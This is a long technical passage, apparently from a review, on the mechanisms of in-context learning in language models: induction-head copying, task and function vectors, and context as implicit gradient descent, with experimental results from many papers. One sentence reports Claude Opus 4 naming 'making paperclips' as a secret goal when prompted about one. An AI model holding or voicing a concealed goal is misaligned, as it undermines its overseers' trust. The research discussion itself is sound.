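Copying can explain why more examples have more effect. A head's attention weights sum to one, and without a good match most of the weight goes to the first token. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first token gets ten times as much weight as each matching answer. One answer then gets 9% of the attention, 10 answers together get 50%, and 100 get 91%. The push towards the copied answer grows and then levels off, even though no part of the network compares hypotheses. Whether such a calculation could still amount to inference is a separate question. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that an induction circuit can combine exact and looser matches into a statistical estimate.

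Copying is an attractive explanation because it relies on parts of the model that researchers have found and can disable. It also explains how the model can use labels that meant nothing before the prompt, such as the numbers after the fruits and animals. An experiment in which every example has the answer Yes can't rule out copying.

### When half the answers are Yes

Bigelow and colleagues' ruthless-character test is harder to explain by copying, because half of the in-character answers are Yes and half are No. Every answer directly follows the marker that opens the assistant's turn. That marker is also the current token when the model is about to answer a new question, so a literal induction head attends about equally to all N earlier answers.

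With 64 Yes answers and 64 No answers, the head raises both logits by the same amount, so the model keeps giving its default answers. A random draw of 128 examples will usually be a little uneven, say 70 Yes and 58 No, which pushes the model slightly towards Yes on every new statement. This makes the model more likely to match the character when the character would answer Yes, but less likely when the character would answer No. Even if the push were strong enough to make the model answer Yes every time, the model would match the character on only half the questions. Llama-3.1-8B did far better than that, so literal copying can't explain its switch to the character's answers.

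Matching by meaning could succeed, but earlier layers would have to leave a summary of each statement at the position of its answer, just as the previous-token head leaves a mark at B. A later head could then compare the new statement with those summaries and copy the answer from the closest match. The head that sorted fruits and animals does something very similar.

But a head that matched only by topic would often fail. Suppose the new statement is "I would keep the extra money if a cashier gave me too much change". In the running example, the closest statement by topic is the one about handing in a lost wallet. The ruthless character answered No to that statement but would answer Yes to this one. To copy the right answer, the head has to match selfish statements with other selfish statements, regardless of topic. The circuit can do this if earlier layers represent selfishness, but then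 much of the explanation lies in that representation and in how the head came to match on it.

*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a similar trap with made-up words. One prompt defines the ending "or" for big things, "um" for one thing and "nak" for many. It includes the example "big one zud = zud-or-um", and the model has to give the form for "big many wug". Copying the endings of the closest example gives "wug-or-um", while applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak". Of 17 models, six clearly preferred the copied answer, eight clearly preferred the correct one, and three fell in between. Model size didn't explain the difference, since Pythia-12B copied and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B did not.

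Yang and colleagues also found that early in OLMo-2-7B's training, the closest example influenced the answer more than the word "many" in the question. This reversed between 336 and 630 billion training tokens, and accuracy rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion. In a smaller model, training that suppressed the heads favouring the copied answer did not make it produce the correct one. Copying may still contribute to the correct answer, since "nak" appears in the prompt, but copying from the most similar example poorly describes what eight of these models do.

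### Traits the prompt never displayed

Any form of copying needs something in the prompt to copy. An instruction such as "Acting as a burnt out employee" contains no examples of burnt-out behaviour, but it still changes how the model writes. Claude Opus 4 gave "making paperclips" as its secret goal after an opening that mentioned a secret goal but didn't say what it was. So copying can't explain every mode switch, though it might explain the ones that examples cause.

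Vocabulary offers a way to test both literal copying and copying by meaning. If a prompt contains "colour" and "organise" and the model then writes "lorry" instead of "truck", literal copying can't explain the choice, because "lorry" never appeared in the prompt. Copying by meaning doesn't explain it either, because "lorry" and "truck" mean the same thing.

The ruthless character allows a stricter test. Two prompts contain the same statements, half answered Yes and half No, but the second reverses every answer, so both contain the same words equally often. After each prompt, the model writes a short note to a colleague who has missed a deadline. If the note is threatening after the first prompt and kind after the second, the words in the statements can't explain the difference, and copying Yes or No wouldn't help the model write the note. A defender of copying could reply that attention heads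 carried over an abstract feature such as ruthlessness, but the network would first have had to work out that trait from how the statements were paired with answers, since nothing else differs between the prompts.

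## The view that examples are compressed into a task vector

A model that works by copying needs the examples when it answers, because the answer comes from whichever earlier position matches best. Alternatively, a model could work out the task from the examples once and then stop using them. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", it might compress the two pairs into one vector for "name the colour" and apply that vector to corn. On this view, a prompt changes the model's behaviour by putting this vector into the residual stream.

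Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, turned this idea into a testable claim. They write S for the examples, x for the query and T([S, x]) for the model's output, and propose that

T([S, x]) = f(x; θ), with θ = A(S)

Here A stands for the early layers, which map the examples to a vector θ at the final arrow, and f stands for the later layers, which apply the task to the query. The equation holds only if θ doesn't depend on the query and the later layers get nothing from the examples except θ. Neither condition obviously holds, because attention gives every layer access to both the examples and the query.

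### Moving a task from one prompt to another

Hendel and colleagues ran the model on the examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →", to keep the real query out of θ. They saved the residual stream at the last arrow after layer L. They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone, to keep the examples out of f, and patched the saved vector in at the arrow after the same layer. The vector comes from a prompt whose query was plum, so it can't contain the answer for corn. If the model now answers "Yellow", the vector must encode the task.

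The experiment tested seven open models, with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, on 18 tasks with one-token answers, such as the next letter, a past tense, a translation or a capital city. Models given only the vector kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy they had with the examples, compared with 10 to 20% for models given neither. Results varied by model and task. LLaMA-13B named capitals correctly 84% of the time with the vector and 86% with examples, but Pythia-2.8B's English-to-Spanish translations were correct only 26% of the time with the vector and 76% with examples. The best L was a similar middle layer in models of different sizes.

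In normal use, a model can still attend to the examples after layer L, so this test alone doesn't show that it relies on θ. Hendel and colleagues therefore kept the examples of one task in the prompt and patched in the vector for another. When the examples turned verbs into the past tense and the vector was for "-ing" forms, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. When the examples picked the last item in a list and the vector was for the first item, it gave the first item 78% of the time. The later layers mostly followed the vector, though the 78% result is consistent with some direct influence from the examples.

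In LLaMA-7B, vectors for the same task were also closer together than vectors for different tasks, even when the examples and the dummy query changed. Passing LLaMA-13B's French-to-English vector through the matrix that produces token scores put "English" and "translate" among the 20 highest-scoring tokens, though neither word appeared in the prompt. In Pythia-12B, however, the same procedure gave mostly single letters and common words such as "in" and "and".

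*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses the comparison of accuracies to define when a task vector has formed successfully. The model must be nearly as accurate with the vector as with the examples, and more accurate than with neither. The definition doesn't cover how the model builds or uses the vector, and Hendel and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain this either.

### Building the vector from attention heads

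Hendel and colleagues patched the whole residual stream at one position. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the particular attention heads that bring the task there. For each task, they ran the model on many prompts that it answered correctly, and averaged each head's output at the last token. They then shuffled the outputs of the examples, so that the pairs no longer illustrated any task. In these shuffled prompts, they replaced one head's output at a time with its average for the task, and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer y:

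indirect effect of a head = P(y | shuffled prompt, head's output replaced) − P(y | shuffled prompt)

Todd and colleagues averaged this effect over prompts and tasks, then selected the heads with the largest averages. In GPT-J, they kept 10 of the 448 heads. The function vector for a task is the sum of the selected heads' average outputs for that task:

v(task) = Σ average output of head h for the task, summed over the selected heads h

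The same heads are used for every task, and only their average outputs differ between tasks. They attend mostly to the answers in the examples, as induction heads would, but some of them don't behave like induction heads on other text with repeated tokens.

The whole procedure for antonyms, with invented probabilities, goes like this:

1. A researcher runs many prompts such as "hot → cold, up → down, big →", each with different words, and saves every head's output at the last arrow. Averaging removes most of what is specific to heat or size and keeps what the antonym prompts have in common.
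2. The researcher shuffles the outputs in another prompt to get "hot → night, up → cold, day → down, dark →". The model gives "light" a probability of 0.10.
3. Replacing one head's output with its antonym average raises the probability of "light" to 0.16, so that head's indirect effect here is 0.06. Replacing another head's output leaves the probability at 0.10, an effect of zero.
4. Over many prompts and tasks, the head with the effect of 0.06 turns out to rank in the top ten. The researcher adds the antonym averages of all ten heads to get the function vector.
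5. The researcher gives the model only "fast →" and adds the function vector to the stream at the arrow, about a third of the way through the layers. The model answers "slow".

The prompts in step 1 need not contain "fast" or "slow", because the vector specifies only the task. The rest of the network produces the answer from what it learned about words in training.

The table gives the average accuracy that Todd and colleagues measured on six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and English-to-French translation. The average includes only queries that the model answers correctly when it has ten good examples.

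| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples and vector | No examples | No examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The vector works better when the prompt contains shuffled examples than when it contains none. Shuffled examples still show the format and the kind of answer required, so the vector probably carries these less well than it carries the relation between input and output.

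The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences, unlike a list of examples in form. Given 'The word "x", means', GPT-J produced an antonym of x within five tokens 1.5% of the time, and adding the vector raised this to 55.2%. In four other sentences, GPT-J with the vector produced antonyms between 46% and 68% of the time. With the English-to-French vector, it continued 'The word "daily" means' with "tous les jours".

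Todd and colleagues tested whether the vector only makes certain words more likely. They built a substitute for the antonym vector that promoted the same top 100 tokens in the same proportions. Without examples, the model produced correct antonyms 4.8% of the time with the substitute, compared with 48.2% with the original. Function vectors also lost most of their effect when added in late layers, which suggests that later layers have to do further computation with them.

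Function vectors can sometimes be combined by arithmetic, but this works much better for some tasks than others. For example, one can start with the vector for copying the last item in a list, add the vector for naming the capital of the first country, and subtract the vector for copying the first item. The result should make the model name the capital of the last country. In GPT-J it did so 60% of the time, compared with 32% when the model was given ten ordinary examples. The same method worked only 7% of the time for "antonym of the last word".

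### Copying heads against function-vector heads

The evidence for copying and the evidence for task vectors came from separate experiments, which used different models and measures of success. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two explanations directly in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B.

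They gave every attention head two scores. For the *induction score*, they repeated a random sequence of 50 tokens and measured how strongly the head attended to the token that followed the current token in the first copy. The *function-vector score* is the average indirect effect described above.

Yin and Steinhardt then compared the top 2% of heads on each score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the other five. Function-vector heads also tended to lie in slightly deeper layers than induction heads. But the two scores were related. In most models, a top function-vector head had an induction score around the 90th to 95th percentile, and a top induction head had a similarly high function-vector score.

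This relation affects ablation experiments, because removing the heads with the highest induction scores also removes some that carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt first ablated heads by score alone, replacing their outputs with averages. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy the most, but removing induction heads still reduced it more than removing random heads.

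They then repeated the experiment, but when ablating induction heads they spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads now reduced accuracy about as much as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two effects grew with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

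The comparison favours function-vector heads in one respect, because their score measures how much they help a model answer correctly in prompts with examples, which is very close to what the ablation experiment measures. The induction score measures only a pattern of attention on random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this problem by using different tasks for scoring and testing, though both sets of tasks had the same format. The result is strong evidence that pure copying heads contribute little to these tasks, but weaker evidence that function vectors are a complete explanation, since a head could help produce the right answer in several ways.

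#### Two measures of in-context learning

In arguing for the copying explanation in 2022, Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt call this the *token-loss difference*. When they used it in place of accuracy, the result reversed. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did, though the gap shrank as models grew.

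The reversal makes sense because the two measures test different things. Şahin and colleagues found that the token-loss difference mostly reflects copying. Ordinary documents repeat many names and phrases but rarely contain ten worked examples of one task. In the accuracy tests, the correct answer often doesn't appear in the prompt, and copying the token that followed an earlier arrow would usually give the wrong word. Both groups called their measure "in-context learning", so their findings seemed to conflict even though they were compatible.

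The choice of metric doesn't fully explain the differing results, because some earlier ablation studies also measured accuracy with examples and still found that induction heads mattered. Yin and Steinhardt attribute this to heads that score highly as both induction heads and function-vector heads. Model size also matters, since much of the early evidence came from very small networks.

#### How the heads develop

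Yin and Steinhardt also tracked the heads through the training of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, but no head changed from a function-vector head into an induction head.

Some function-vector heads have high induction scores early in training that later fall, possibly because copying is an easy first step towards a more useful mechanism. An induction head already attends to the outputs of earlier examples, so training would only need to change what it takes from them. Yin and Steinhardt favour this explanation but note that it doesn't cover function-vector heads whose induction scores were always low. They also consider whether the heads keep doing induction alongside their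 new role, and their scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied. If so, removing function-vector heads with no sign of induction should matter less, but it still hurt accuracy a lot. Accuracy began to rise when induction heads appeared, well before function-vector heads did, so copying may matter more early in training than at the end.

### Copying roles instead of words

The two kinds of heads may have more in common than their scores suggest. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama3-70B continues patterns of random tokens. In a prompt such as "sun fork sun, lamp tree lamp, river coin", the correct continuation is "river". This prompt follows the pattern ABA, and others follow ABB. After two complete examples, the model was right 95% of the time.

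The experiments point to three stages. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* at the third word of each example attend to the earlier word it repeats and record a role, such as "same as the first". In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* at the end of the prompt attend to the third words of the earlier examples and predict that the next word will have the same role. In late layers, *retrieval heads* find the word with that role in the current example and copy it, giving "river". The middle stage applies the induction rule to roles instead of words.

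To test this, the researchers patched activations between prompts in which the same word had different roles, and the answers changed as expected. Ablating the strongest heads in any of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero, whereas ablating the weakest heads in the same layers did so only when nearly all the heads in the model had been removed.

Across all heads, the symbolic induction score correlated at 0.82 with the function-vector score, but at only 0.13 with the ordinary induction score. Yang, Campbell and colleagues conclude that the outputs of symbolic induction heads act as function vectors. If this is true in general, an abstract kind of copying could produce function vectors. But they calculated both scores on the ABA and ABB patterns, so the correlation shows only that the two measures pick out the same heads for one kind of task. The heads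 that carry the "antonym" or "capital city" tasks might work differently.

### When one vector is too little

The tasks so far are mostly simple. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, argue that a single vector has a built-in limit. They propose that a task vector works like one extra example, made by blending the real ones. To see why this would be a limit, consider a simplified transformer without softmax, in which each example is an input vector xᵢ paired with an output vector yᵢ. Such a network can predict the answer to a new query x as Wx, where W is proportional to

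y₁x₁ᵀ + y₂x₂ᵀ + … + yₙxₙᵀ

Each term is one example's output, scaled by how similar the query is to that example's input. If a single blended example replaces all the examples, only one term remains. W is then a *rank-one* matrix, so every answer is a multiple of the same vector.

Suppose the task maps in both directions, as in switching the case of any letter ("a → A", "B → b"). W must turn x into y and y into x. The outputs of a rank-one matrix all lie on a single line, so y = cx for some number c. Then x = Wy = cWx = cy = c²x, so c must be 1 or −1. A rank-one W can therefore swap x and y only if they are identical or exact opposites.

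Dong and colleagues tested this prediction on Llama-7B with prompts of ten examples:

| Task | Vector, one direction | Vector, reverse direction | Vector, both directions mixed | Examples, both directions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 91% | 99% | 55% | 100% |
| English and Italian | 78% | 74% | 47% | 70% |
| Verb and "-ing" form | 95% | 97% | 41% | 80% |

For upper and lower case, the vector led to the correct letter but often in the wrong case. Two tasks were exceptions, as the mathematics predicts. Copying, where input and output are identical, reached 98% with the vector. Antonyms reached 73%, compared with 83% with examples. A model might represent antonyms as near-exact opposites, which makes them an unusually favourable case for the task-vector view. The proof covers only simplified networks, and the later layers of a real transformer could in principle do more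 with one vector, but the results suggest that Llama-7B has a similar limit.

This limit does not affect the ruthless character. A rank-one map could reduce each statement to one number, roughly how selfish it is, and turn high numbers into Yes and low ones into No. One vector could therefore produce the right mix of Yes and No answers, which literal copying could not.

Using more vectors helps a little. Dong and colleagues placed a different task vector at every arrow in a prompt that also contained four examples. Llama-13B's accuracy on two-way tasks was 67.2% with the examples alone, 70.4% with one added vector and 72.5% with several.

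Task vectors work less well on tasks that depend on the details of a longer input. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, tested both kinds of vector on newer models. Given eight examples, Qwen3-8B reversed sequences correctly 67% of the time, compared with 9% using Hendel's method and 21% using Todd's. When removing duplicates from a sequence, it scored 77% with examples, 9% with Hendel's method and 57% with Todd's. Both methods still scored well above 90% on converting words to upper case.

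Xiong and colleagues then derived an exact formula for what the examples do to an attention head. Let u′ be the head's output if it ignored the examples, w the share of its attention that does not go to them, and b what it takes from them. Its actual output u is

u = w·u′ + b

A plain task vector resembles b because it adds the same thing whatever the query. The factor w also reduces what the head takes from the query, so its effect varies with the query. Xiong and colleagues averaged w and b over many queries, for each head and each kind of position in the prompt, and then applied the averages to new queries given without examples. With these averages, Qwen3-8B scored 60% on reversing and 66% on removing duplicates.

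The results depended on where the method was applied as well as on the formula. Applying it to Qwen3-4B only at the fixed parts of the prompt, such as the arrow, reduced accuracy on reversing from 39% to 8%, while translation stayed at 67%. For reversing, the examples evidently also change how the model processes the items in the sequence and the answer it is writing, which a vector at the final arrow can't fully reproduce. The compression that Hendel and colleagues found therefore describes short word-to-word tasks well, but not tasks like reversing.

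### One task or several possible tasks

A vector that stands for one task looks hard to reconcile with the latent-inference account, in which the model averages over several hypotheses. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, write that average as

P(y | x, S) = ∫ P(y | x, v) P(v | S) dv

This is Xie and colleagues' mixture formula, with a task v in place of a concept and an integral in place of a sum. A model that kept only one value of v would be using a *point estimate*, a single best guess with no measure of its uncertainty.

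A point estimate and an average over tasks give different predictions when the examples are ambiguous. "France → Paris, Italy → Rome" could mean "name the capital" or "name the largest city". If those tasks have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the next query is "Australia →", averaging gives Canberra a probability of about 0.7 and Sydney about 0.3, while a point estimate gives Canberra nearly all the probability. Canberra is the top answer either way, so measuring accuracy, as nearly all the experiments above did, can't distinguish the two.

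Kwon and colleagues therefore use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare a model's full output probabilities with examples and with a task vector. On four text-classification datasets, accuracy was generally higher when the two matched more closely. On a larger set of eight, existing vectors fell well short of the examples: LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 82.7% with examples, 70.8% with Hendel's method, 66.8% with Todd's and 63.5% with neither examples nor a vector. A new method that calculates a different vector for each query reached 75.5% and matched the probabilities produced with examples more closely on all eight datasets. Fixed vectors clearly lose something, but these results don't show whether it is uncertainty about the task or other information, such as details of the query.

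A single vector could still represent uncertainty. The stream might contain 0.7 of the vector for capitals and 0.3 of the vector for largest cities, and later layers might turn this blend into the corresponding probabilities. In the invented calculation for the ruthless character, the posterior after three answers was 0.39, and a vector could encode that number in its length or direction. But later layers might instead treat a blend as a third task, or use only the larger part.

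In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that about 70 of Llama-3-8B's 4,096 directions seemed to carry most of the information about relations such as country and capital. Patching only those directions from a good prompt into a corrupted one restored 79% of the lost accuracy, while patching all the others restored none. However, both prompts contained the same query, and the patch came at layer 30 of 32, so it may have carried the answer as well as the task. Hendel's experiment ruled out that possibility by using a dummy query.

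Tang and colleagues then measured the position along these directions for 50 different sets of examples per relation. The positions were widely scattered when each set had one example and moved closer together as examples were added, mostly between one and four. Tang and colleagues interpret this as shrinking uncertainty about the task. But they measured the scatter across prompts, and a model that made one confident guess per prompt would show the same pattern, because guesses based on more examples agree more often. To test whether a vector expresses uncertainty within a single prompt, researchers would need to use examples with a known correct posterior and check whether the proportions of the competing task vectors match it.

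## The view that the context acts like a step of training

A model can compress examples into a task vector, but the experiments on task vectors don't show how it calculates one. One proposal is that the examples change the model's activations much as gradient descent changes its weights in training. Gradient descent calculates how a model's error would change with each weight, then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

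### A gradient step made of attention

The clearest case is linear regression, which von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, worked out in full. Each example is an input vector xᵢ with an output yᵢ, and the goal is a matrix W that makes Wxᵢ close to yᵢ. The error to reduce is

L(W) = ½ Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)², summed over the examples

One step of gradient descent with step size η changes W by −η Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢᵀ. If W starts at zero, every prediction is zero, so each example's error comes entirely from its output yᵢ. The step then gives

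W = η Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ

Multiplying this W by a new input x_q gives the prediction:

prediction = η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_q)

A *linear attention* head, which has no softmax, computes the same sum. If the query is x_q, the keys are the xᵢ and the *values* (what the head takes from each position) are the yᵢ, the head's output is the prediction above, with η built into its fixed matrices. The network produces the output that W would have given without computing W.

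Dong and colleagues used the same sum to study the limits of task vectors. The sum also looks a lot like copying by meaning, since it gives more weight to examples that resemble the new input, so the two views overlap.

This construction shows only that suitable weights exist. To test whether training finds them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear-attention layer on random regression problems with ten examples each. Its predictions almost exactly matched those from one gradient step with the best step size, and both got worse in the same way when the test inputs were larger than those in training. After a correction for scale, averaging the trained weights with the hand-built ones left the error unchanged. This is good evidence that training had found the same procedure rather than a different one with similar outputs.

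Networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. They matched a variant called GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step, using the inputs in the prompt. In another experiment, where xᵢ and yᵢ arrived as separate tokens, as they would in text, a two-layer network matched only one gradient step. Its first layer seemed to merge each input with its output, much as the previous-token head adds information about the preceding token for an induction head to use. The match was weaker in networks with softmax and other standard parts, and von Oswald's team expected the results to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

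### One step compared with Bayes' rule

A small example shows when a gradient step agrees with Bayesian inference. Suppose a prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the task is to estimate w in y = wx. Assume that w has a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1, and that each y includes random noise with a variance of 1. The posterior mean of w is

Σ xᵢyᵢ / (Σ xᵢ² + 1) = 10 / 6 = 1.67

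The 1 in the denominator is the noise variance divided by the prior variance. It pulls the estimate from 2, the value that fits both pairs exactly, towards zero. Statisticians call this formula *ridge regression*. One gradient step from zero gives 10η, so a step size of η = 1/6 gives exactly the Bayesian answer.

The agreement ends when the pairs appear more than once, as repeated observations:

| Times each pair appears | Bayes | One step, η = 1/6 | One step on the average error |
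|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 1.96 | 16.67 | 1.67 |

The Bayesian estimate moves towards 2 as the evidence grows. The fixed step overshoots because every repetition adds the same amount again. Averaging the error over the examples, as von Oswald and colleagues do, stops the overshoot, but then the extra evidence has no effect. The step matches the Bayesian estimate every time only if its size adapts to the data as 1 / (Σ xᵢ² + 1), which is 1/6 in the first row and 1/11 in the second.

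With several input dimensions, the ideal step size becomes a matrix, which scales some directions more than others. Gradient descent with such a matrix is called *preconditioned*. Ahn and colleagues, in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023), studied the best possible single layer. According to the summary in *Context Collapse* (2026), that layer takes one preconditioned step. The matrix is part of the layer's fixed weights, so it can suit a typical prompt but can't adjust to a particular one. A deeper network can, for instance, take repeated small gradient steps, which converge on the posterior mean if the error includes a penalty on large weights.

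Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, found that a transformer's depth affects which learning method its predictions resemble. They trained ordinary softmax transformers on regression problems. Without noise in the data, one-layer networks came closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Networks with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched ordinary least squares, the limit of the Bayesian answer as noise goes to zero. When they added noise, a large transformer's predictions were closest to ridge regression with exactly the penalty that Bayes' rule requires, at every noise level they tried.

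Akyürek and colleagues also trained probes on the network's activations. The probes could recover the sum Σ yᵢxᵢ from around layer 7 and the estimated weights from around layer 12. A gradient step from zero produces that sum, but ridge regression also uses it, so finding it doesn't show which method the network uses. A deep network can evidently give the Bayesian answer, perhaps by a series of gradient steps or by some other method.

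### Language models trained on ordinary text

All of these networks trained on nothing but regression problems. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, extended the idea to language models. If softmax is left out, the output of a head with query q splits into two parts:

output = (W₀ + ΔW)q, where ΔW = Σ (value of token i)(key of token i)ᵀ, summed over the tokens in the examples

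W₀ is what the head would apply without the examples, and ΔW looks like a change in weights. Dai and colleagues therefore describe in-context learning as implicit *fine-tuning* (further training of an existing model on new examples). The algebra is right, but it is weak evidence for learning. The values in the regression case were the errors that the step corrects, but in a language model they are whatever the head's matrices produce, and the formula doesn't guarantee that adding them reduces any error.

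Dai's team also compared fine-tuning with putting examples in the prompt, using GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters and six sets of classification questions. They fine-tuned only the key and value matrices, in a single pass over the same examples. With the examples in the prompt, the models correctly answered 86% and 89% of the questions that fine-tuning had corrected. The two methods' changes to the attention outputs had average cosine similarities of 0.19 and 0.23, where 1 means the same direction and random changes score about 0.

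Both results are weaker than they look. On one set of film reviews, the smaller model scored 93% with examples in the prompt and 74% after fine-tuning. A method that answers 93% of questions correctly will also get right most of the questions that a weaker method corrects, whether or not the two work alike. The similarity test has a more serious problem. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) reports that untrained transformers score about as high on it as trained models, even though they can't learn from examples in a prompt. Part of the original similarity score also came from rescaling the vectors before subtracting them, which can give two random changes a score of 0.25 if they are large enough.

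Deutch and colleagues also point out a structural mismatch. In fine-tuning, the change to a layer depends on the layers after it, because the error travels backwards from the output, but when a model reads a prompt, each layer depends only on earlier ones. Gradient descent can be given the same restriction by training each layer on its own prediction of the next token. This raised the average similarity from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low.

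#### Possible weights and actual weights

The main objection in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) is that this research often confuses two claims. The first is that some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent, and the second is that training on ordinary text produces such weights. The regression results support the first claim, but an explanation of how language models behave needs the second.

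The hand-built weights are also implausible for a language model. They include the factor η/N, where N is the number of examples, but fixed weights can't change with the length of the prompt. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would have to be zero, and the real matrices are far less sparse.

Shen and colleagues then tested how LLaMA-7B responds to order. A gradient step on a whole batch of examples adds up their contributions, so their order can't matter. With eight news articles as examples, in ten different orders, the model's output probabilities varied considerably. They varied less after fine-tuning, even with methods that process examples one at a time. This counts heavily against a literal batch gradient step, and less heavily against looser versions of the idea. (Order effects are awkward for some Bayesian accounts too.)

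The ten most probable next tokens also overlapped less between prompting and fine-tuning than between two prompts with the same examples in different orders. Fine-tuning on eight examples gave 42% accuracy on the news articles, and it took 512 examples to reach 69%. The test was slightly unfair to the theory, because the fine-tuning ran for 200 passes over the examples, while the theory describes one step or a few. Shen's team also couldn't search every part of the network for a smaller model that the prompt might be training. They concluded that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

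### A weight change that replaces the prompt

A later result avoids the assumptions about linear attention. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, consider a block in which attention passes its output to a feed-forward network, whose first operation is to multiply by a matrix W. Let a be the attention output without the context, and let δ be the difference the context makes. With the context, the feed-forward network starts from W(a + δ). It would start from exactly the same numbers without the context if W changed by

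ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

because ΔW times a is Wδ. In one dimension, take W = 3, a = 2 and δ = 1. With the context, the result is 3 × 3 = 9. Without it, ΔW is 3 × 1 × 2 / 4 = 1.5, and the changed weight gives 4.5 × 2 = 9. The matrix ΔW always has rank one, so it is about the simplest change a matrix can have. In blocks that add their input back to their output, the context's effect also includes an added vector, which resembles a task vector. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the proof to the blocks of Google's Gemma models and to networks with many layers.

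The identity shows that a prompt can have exactly the effect of a change in weights, so the fact that a model's weights stay fixed doesn't mean it can't be learning from its prompt.

The identity doesn't imply that the model is learning, because it holds for any prompt, including gibberish, and for any weights, including random ones in an untrained network. Dherin and colleagues also write the effect of successive tokens as a series of gradient steps, but they acknowledge that any series of changes can take that form if one chooses the error function afterwards. Their experiments are more informative. In transformers trained on regression, the implicit weight changes and real fine-tuning reduced the error in similar ways and pointed in similar directions.

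The implicit change also differs for every query, because a and δ do. In the running example, the same ruthless answers would correspond to one ΔW for a statement about money and another for a statement about a friend. Fine-tuning, by contrast, makes one change that applies to all queries. Dherin's team approximated the many changes with a single one in a one-layer regression model. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) tested a fixed change based on the same formula on six word tasks in a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The fixed change scored only 13%, compared with 89% for examples in the prompt, but only its layer and strength were tuned, so a better version may exist.

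### Prompting and fine-tuning on the same examples

Skianis and Likas mostly study a different kind of weight change. They gave AI models such as Claude Fable 5.1 the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B and 16 examples of a task, and let them edit the weights without gradient descent. The edited versions of Qwen averaged between 88% and 93% accuracy with no examples in the prompt. In 89 of the 138 runs the researchers annotated, the main strategy was to build a task vector into the weights. A weight change can therefore reproduce the effect of a prompt without a gradient step, so a resemblance between prompting and fine-tuning is weaker evidence that context acts like a step of training.

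The fine-tuned versions of the model moderately resembled the prompted model. They gave the same answer as it did on 81 to 83% of items, but two methods that are each right almost 90% of the time would agree on nearly 80% even if their mistakes were unrelated. The fine-tuned versions repeated only 13 to 18% of the prompted model's mistakes. When the questions and answers were worded in a new way, the prompted model's accuracy was 89%, but one fine-tuned version's accuracy fell to 48%.

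In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested Llama3-8B on a task with almost no inherent meaning. The model had to sort pairs of whole numbers below 100 into two classes, "Baz" and "Rud", separated by a straight line. Prompting and fine-tuning reached similar accuracy at similar speeds, but they generalised differently. With few examples, the prompted model tended to reuse the label of a pair that shared a number with the new one, and it favoured boundaries that depended on which number was larger. If the labels strictly alternated in the prompt, the model gave every new pair the next label in the alternation, whatever its numbers. That looks like copying a pattern of labels, which a gradient step on the pairs themselves wouldn't produce.

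The activations differed too. By the middle layers of the fine-tuned model, they had collapsed into two opposite directions, one for each label, while in the prompted model they still contained a lot of detail about the particular numbers.

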